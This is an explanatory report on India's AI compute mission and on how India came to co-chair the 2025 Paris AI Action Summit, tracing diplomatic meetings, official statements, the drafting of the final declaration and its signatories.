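The mission has also been slow to spend. In its first financial year, the government cut the allocation from about ₹552 crore to ₹173 crore, less than 2% of the five-year outlay, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The government then provided ₹2,000 crore for the following year. Two of the first ten GPU suppliers had not installed their chips by mid-2025, though their deadline was not until 7 August.

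The government replied at the start of 2025 that it had built a large facility quickly. It said that ten months after the launch, India had 18,693 GPUs, about nine times as many as the Chinese developer DeepSeek and two thirds as many as ChatGPT. The claim about speed is fair if one counts from approval to contracts. The comparison with DeepSeek is much weaker, because India's total covers several kinds of chip in ten companies' data centres, and many users have to share them.

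ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports further results from another of Prasada's answers. By then the mission had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, and several teams had released their models, including two from Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The mission had also ordered a large AI computer for a government data centre in Delhi, a departure from the policy of leaving hardware to private companies.

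The same answer suggests that a shortage of GPUs was no longer the main problem. The mission had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects. A pool of 38,000 GPUs could supply that many hours in about ten days, though the total may leave out the time given to the foundation-model teams.

*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes a senior official admitting in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. Under the original scheme, the mission paid only when an approved user did, so the companies bore the cost of idle chips. For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive, which moves the risk of idle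 chips to the state.

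## How India became co-chair of the Paris summit

France invited India to co-chair the Paris summit before 15 January 2025, when a French minister first mentioned the role in public. Neither government seems to have published the date of the invitation. The official accounts of Modi and Macron's three meetings in 2024 show that India supported the summit from early on, but they include no role for India in running it.

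### Three meetings in 2024

Macron visited India on 25 and 26 January 2024 as chief guest at its Republic Day, six months after Modi had been guest of honour at France's national day. One paragraph of their long joint statement, republished by France Alumni India (2024), is about AI. In it, they wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy and to serve the public good, and India "welcomed the forthcoming French Summit on AI".

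That was a small commitment, since France had announced its plans at Bletchley almost three months earlier. The leaders did mention that France had applied to co-chair the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure, which Modi launched in 2019. They would probably have mentioned co-chairing the AI summit too if they had already agreed to it.

Modi and Macron met again on 14 June at the G7 summit in Italy, ten days after the Indian election count. According to Modi's website, narendramodi.in, they agreed to expand cooperation on AI and to work closely on the French summit and on a UN oceans conference, also in France. The communiqué from Macron's office, published by France Alumni India as *G7 Summit in Borgo Egnazia, Italy* (2024), listed energy, defence, research, culture, tax reform and vaccines, but not AI. Governments choose what to include in these accounts, so the leaders may well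 have discussed the summit. But both offices are unlikely to have left out an agreement to run it together.

The third meeting took place in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November, twelve weeks before the summit opened. Modi welcomed Macron's "initiative" to organise the summit, according to the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister meets with President of France* (2024). Describing the summit as Macron's initiative suggests that India had not yet accepted the co-chair role, although the two sides could have agreed to keep it quiet until France was ready to announce it.

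### The announcement in January 2025

On 12 December the French presidency told reporters that it had invited 90 countries, including India. In Lokmat Times' *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024), French officials called India "very important" and said they were working closely with it before the summit. They still described India as one of the 90, though their comments could hint at a larger role.

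Macron then mentioned Modi in his annual speech to French ambassadors, almost certainly on Monday 6 January. The Associated Press, which covered the speech as it happened, gives that date in a report carried by Newsday (2025). NewsDrum's *PM Modi to visit France in February* (2025), a news agency story from Friday 10 January, places the speech "earlier this week". ThePrint's *PM Modi to attend AI Action Summit in France on February 10-11*, a story from a different agency, India's ANI, dates it to a Friday, which would be 10 January.

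Macron told the ambassadors that Modi would attend the summit and also make a state visit. He listed India, the United States, China and the Gulf states among the powers with a role to play in AI. Neither Indian report mentions a co-chair. Both quote only a few sentences of the speech, but an Indian news agency is unlikely to have left out such an honour for the prime minister.

The first known public mention of India as co-chair came on 15 January, when the minister Clara Chappaz announced after a cabinet meeting in Paris that the summit would be "co-chaired with India", as Agence France-Presse reported in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). India confirmed this on 24 January, when Randhir Jaiswal, the spokesman for the Ministry of External Affairs, told a weekly briefing that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair and that "we have accepted the invitation", according to NDTV's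 *PM Modi To Participate As Co-Chair At AI Summit In France* (2025). Northeast Herald's *Narendra Modi to attend Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in France, confirms MEA* (2025) described this as the Indian government's first official announcement about the event.

The French Foreign Ministry's web page *AI Action Summit* (2025) also describes the summit as co-chaired with India. The ministry published the page between those two dates, on 22 January 2025, but last updated it in March 2026, so it could have added the phrase later.

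Together, these documents are consistent with India being invited between late November and mid-January. An earlier private understanding is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

### India's year at the head of GPAI

India had spent much of the intervening year chairing GPAI, which France and Canada launched in 2020 with India as a founding member. The chairmanship began with a summit in New Delhi in December 2023, where members adopted a declaration on trustworthy AI. India also promoted what it called "Collaborative AI", the idea that countries should have fair access to the computing power, data and other resources that AI requires. Modi and Macron endorsed this the following month, in the same paragraph in which India welcomed the French summit.

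GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi again on 3 July 2024, six weeks after Seoul. They agreed to combine GPAI with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to give members of either body equal standing. Equal standing helped India, which does not belong to the OECD and would otherwise have had less say in its AI work.

Neither meeting created binding rules, but both showed that India could chair talks among governments with different interests, including France, and get them to agree on a text. It is harder to show that this influenced Macron. The January 2024 joint statement mentions GPAI and the French summit together, but it was issued before most of India's year as chair.

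### What French officials said about the choice

Macron gave the most direct explanation in a speech on the evening of 10 February 2025 (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, official transcript). He said that he and Modi had wanted to chair the summit together because they both believed in AI that serves humanity. Switching to English, he linked their "co-leadership" to an "inclusive message". He also described a shared belief in an open world, in which France could work with American, Chinese and Indian companies regardless of geopolitics.

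Macron gave these reasons after the decision, in a speech mostly about €109 billion of investment in France. They would apply to many countries, and he did not explain why he had preferred India to another large developing country such as Brazil.

The French ambassador to India, Thierry Mathou, was more specific in The Times of India the next day. In *‘India-France will harness AI’s potential for global good’*, Mathou (2025) pointed to the two countries' strategic partnership, their shared history as founders of GPAI and their work on digital public infrastructure. This term covers the identity, payment and document systems that India has built for use across its economy. Some practical cooperation already existed, as visitors to the Eiffel Tower could pay through India's payment system. Mathou also saw India as important in making sure that AI left nobody behind. However, he had good reason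 to be generous, as he was an ambassador writing for Indian readers during Modi's visit.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, did not explain the choice of India as co-chair when she spoke to a parliamentary committee on 5 February. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she described a French and European "third way" in AI, separate from the American and Chinese approaches and based on smaller, open-source models. One member of parliament mentioned that France was organising the summit with India, but Bouverot did not address this in her reply.

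She did discuss the value of having a developing country as host a year later, in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she argued that a summit in India showed that AI was a worldwide change and not the privilege of a few nations or companies. She was talking about India's own summit, so the remark is little evidence about the decision France had made before Paris.

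### What analysts inferred

Analysts have put more weight on geopolitics. Sylvia Malinbaum of Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, said that Macron and Modi shared "values of independence and strategic autonomy", meaning the freedom to act without depending on a larger power. Pene-Lassus quoted her in the Nikkei Asia article *India's Modi heads to Paris as co-chair of AI summit*. Malinbaum compared India's tradition of non-alignment with France's wish for a path between the United States and China, and thought India might feel better understood by France than by other Western countries. The German broadcaster DW similarly presented the co-hosts as two powers trying to counter the American and Chinese lead in AI.

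The two governments themselves use the phrase "strategic autonomy", mostly in connection with defence, space and nuclear energy. It appears in the January 2024 joint statement and in India's account of the Rio meeting. Malinbaum infers that it also applies to the AI summit, which is reasonable given what Bouverot told parliament.

Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave two other reasons. First, critics of Bletchley had complained that developing countries were there mainly for show, and choosing a co-chair from among them was an obvious response. Second, Ray saw India and the EU moving closer on digital regulation, since India was considering a competition law for large platforms and a new Digital India Act. The second reason is weaker because both Indian laws were only proposals, while the EU's rules were already taking effect.

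Amber Sinha, a researcher on technology and society, argued in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that the Modi government pursues the chair of international forums as "prestige projects". These roles give it an audience for national schemes such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity system, as India's G20 presidency did in 2023. This helps explain why India agreed to co-chair the Paris summit, but it does not explain France's decision to invite it.

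France's need for a developing country as co-chair is the explanation best supported by French officials' own words, including Macron's remarks to the ambassadors and his "inclusive message" in Paris. India was the natural candidate because Modi and Macron knew each other well and their countries already led the International Solar Alliance together. France also had much other business with India. The joint statement at the end of Modi's visit covers submarines, helicopter engines and small nuclear reactors (Embassy of India in Paris, 2025). No official has linked any of this to the summit, but it gave Macron another reason to offer Modi a prominent place.

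### What India did as co-chair

France organised the event, chose the venue and sent the invitations. Modi's most visible task was to open the leaders' plenary session on 11 February, at Macron's invitation. According to a summary by the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), he called for common standards that would address risks and build trust, and argued that governance also had to promote innovation. He wanted everyone to have access to AI, particularly people in developing countries. He offered to share India's experience with digital public infrastructure and said India was building its own large language model.

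Sinha called the speech "extremely generic" but noted that its emphasis on access matched India's message at the G20. Modi also gave a closing address. Greater Kashmir's *“AI Foundation” and “Council for Sustainable AI” established at Paris Summit* reports that he welcomed both bodies and congratulated France on the summit.

Indian and French officials also held two 90-minute policy roundtables with people from outside government. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, describes both in detail.

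- **Bengaluru, 25 January.** Abhishek Singh and Marc Lamy, the French consul general in the city, chaired a closed meeting at the Indian Institute of Science. Its title promised a "roadmap" for the summit.
- **Paris, 10 February.** Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, and Amit Shukla of India's Ministry of External Affairs chaired the second at Sciences Po university. It was an official side event of the summit.

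The participants discussed models for Indian languages, the workers who label training data, and energy use, among other subjects. They disagreed about "sovereign" AI models. Some saw national models as a step towards strategic autonomy, while others worried about fragmentation and new barriers to cooperation. The published account does not name the speakers or include any proposed wording for the summit's final statement.

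The claim that India influenced the summit rests mainly on accounts of its part in the working groups. The adviser's office reports that speakers highlighted India's "contributions to the summit's themes" and the working groups devoted to them. Mathou wrote that France and India worked together in the five groups, which covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Sinha, who otherwise criticized the government, agreed that India had taken an active part in the groups.

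India was one of many participants. The French foreign ministry counted more than 800 people in the preparatory groups and about 30 countries and international institutions on the steering committee. The groups had met regularly since summer 2024, months before anyone publicly called India co-chair. India could have influenced them, but as an ordinary member rather than as co-chair.

The drafting of the final statement left even less time. According to an internal EU note, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. So a draft existed the day before Chappaz announced India's role, and the second roundtable took place after the text was finished. The Bengaluru meeting took place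 between two of the drafts and could have led to changes, but there is no sign that it did.

EU officials revised or helped revise the text in response to comments from member states. No one has documented India doing as much. The note describes France as the organiser and does not mention India, but this is weak evidence that India had no role, because the note is about EU procedure and Indian diplomats may have negotiated directly with the French. India's effect on the wording will remain unknown until one of the governments publishes the drafts or its correspondence.

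### The Paris statement and its signatories

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Like the Seoul texts, it is not binding. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) opens with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. The signatories wanted to make AI open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They also committed to wider access, better international coordination and AI that does less damage to the environment.

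Safety takes up only a small part of the statement. In the French version, published by the Gendarmerie nationale, the signatories credit Bletchley and Seoul with strengthening cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The statement sets no thresholds for severe risks, although the ministers in Seoul, including India's, had hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit.

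The statement also introduced a platform for public interest AI. A footnote lists its nine founding countries as India, France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Macron launched the platform as Current AI, with $400 million from governments and private backers, according to the Atlantic Council. India also joined a coalition on sustainable AI that France set up with two UN agencies.

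India and China both signed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and neither immediately explained why, Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day. A British spokesperson later complained that the text was not practical enough on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. India, which had been outside the leaders' texts in Seoul, had now co-chaired a summit whose statement two leading members of the Seoul group did not sign.

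Published counts of the signatories range from 58 to 64. There are two main reasons:

- **The list grew.** The French presidency said on 11 February that more countries might still sign. It gave a total of 58 countries in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* and 61 in AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025).
- **Some signatories are not countries.** Climate Action reached 63 by adding the EU and the African Union Commission to the 61 countries.

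HCAMag's figure of 64 probably includes one more late signature. The Indian government's figure of 60 countries may be an intermediate count or a round number.

### The choice of India as next host

Modi said in his closing address that India would be happy to host the next summit. Macron's office confirmed the choice of India the same day. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, also confirmed it that day and expected the summit to take place later in 2025, according to OdishaBytes. The joint statement of 12 February added only that France "welcomed" the decision.

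It is unclear who made that decision or whether any other country wanted to host. The summits have no formal selection process, and the French and Indian governments may have decided this when they agreed to share the chair. If so, the co-chairmanship was partly a handover from one host to the next, which would also explain why India was named co-chair so late and had so little organising to do. India held the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a little later than Krishnan had expected, and Macron attended during an official visit, according to PMIndia (2026).
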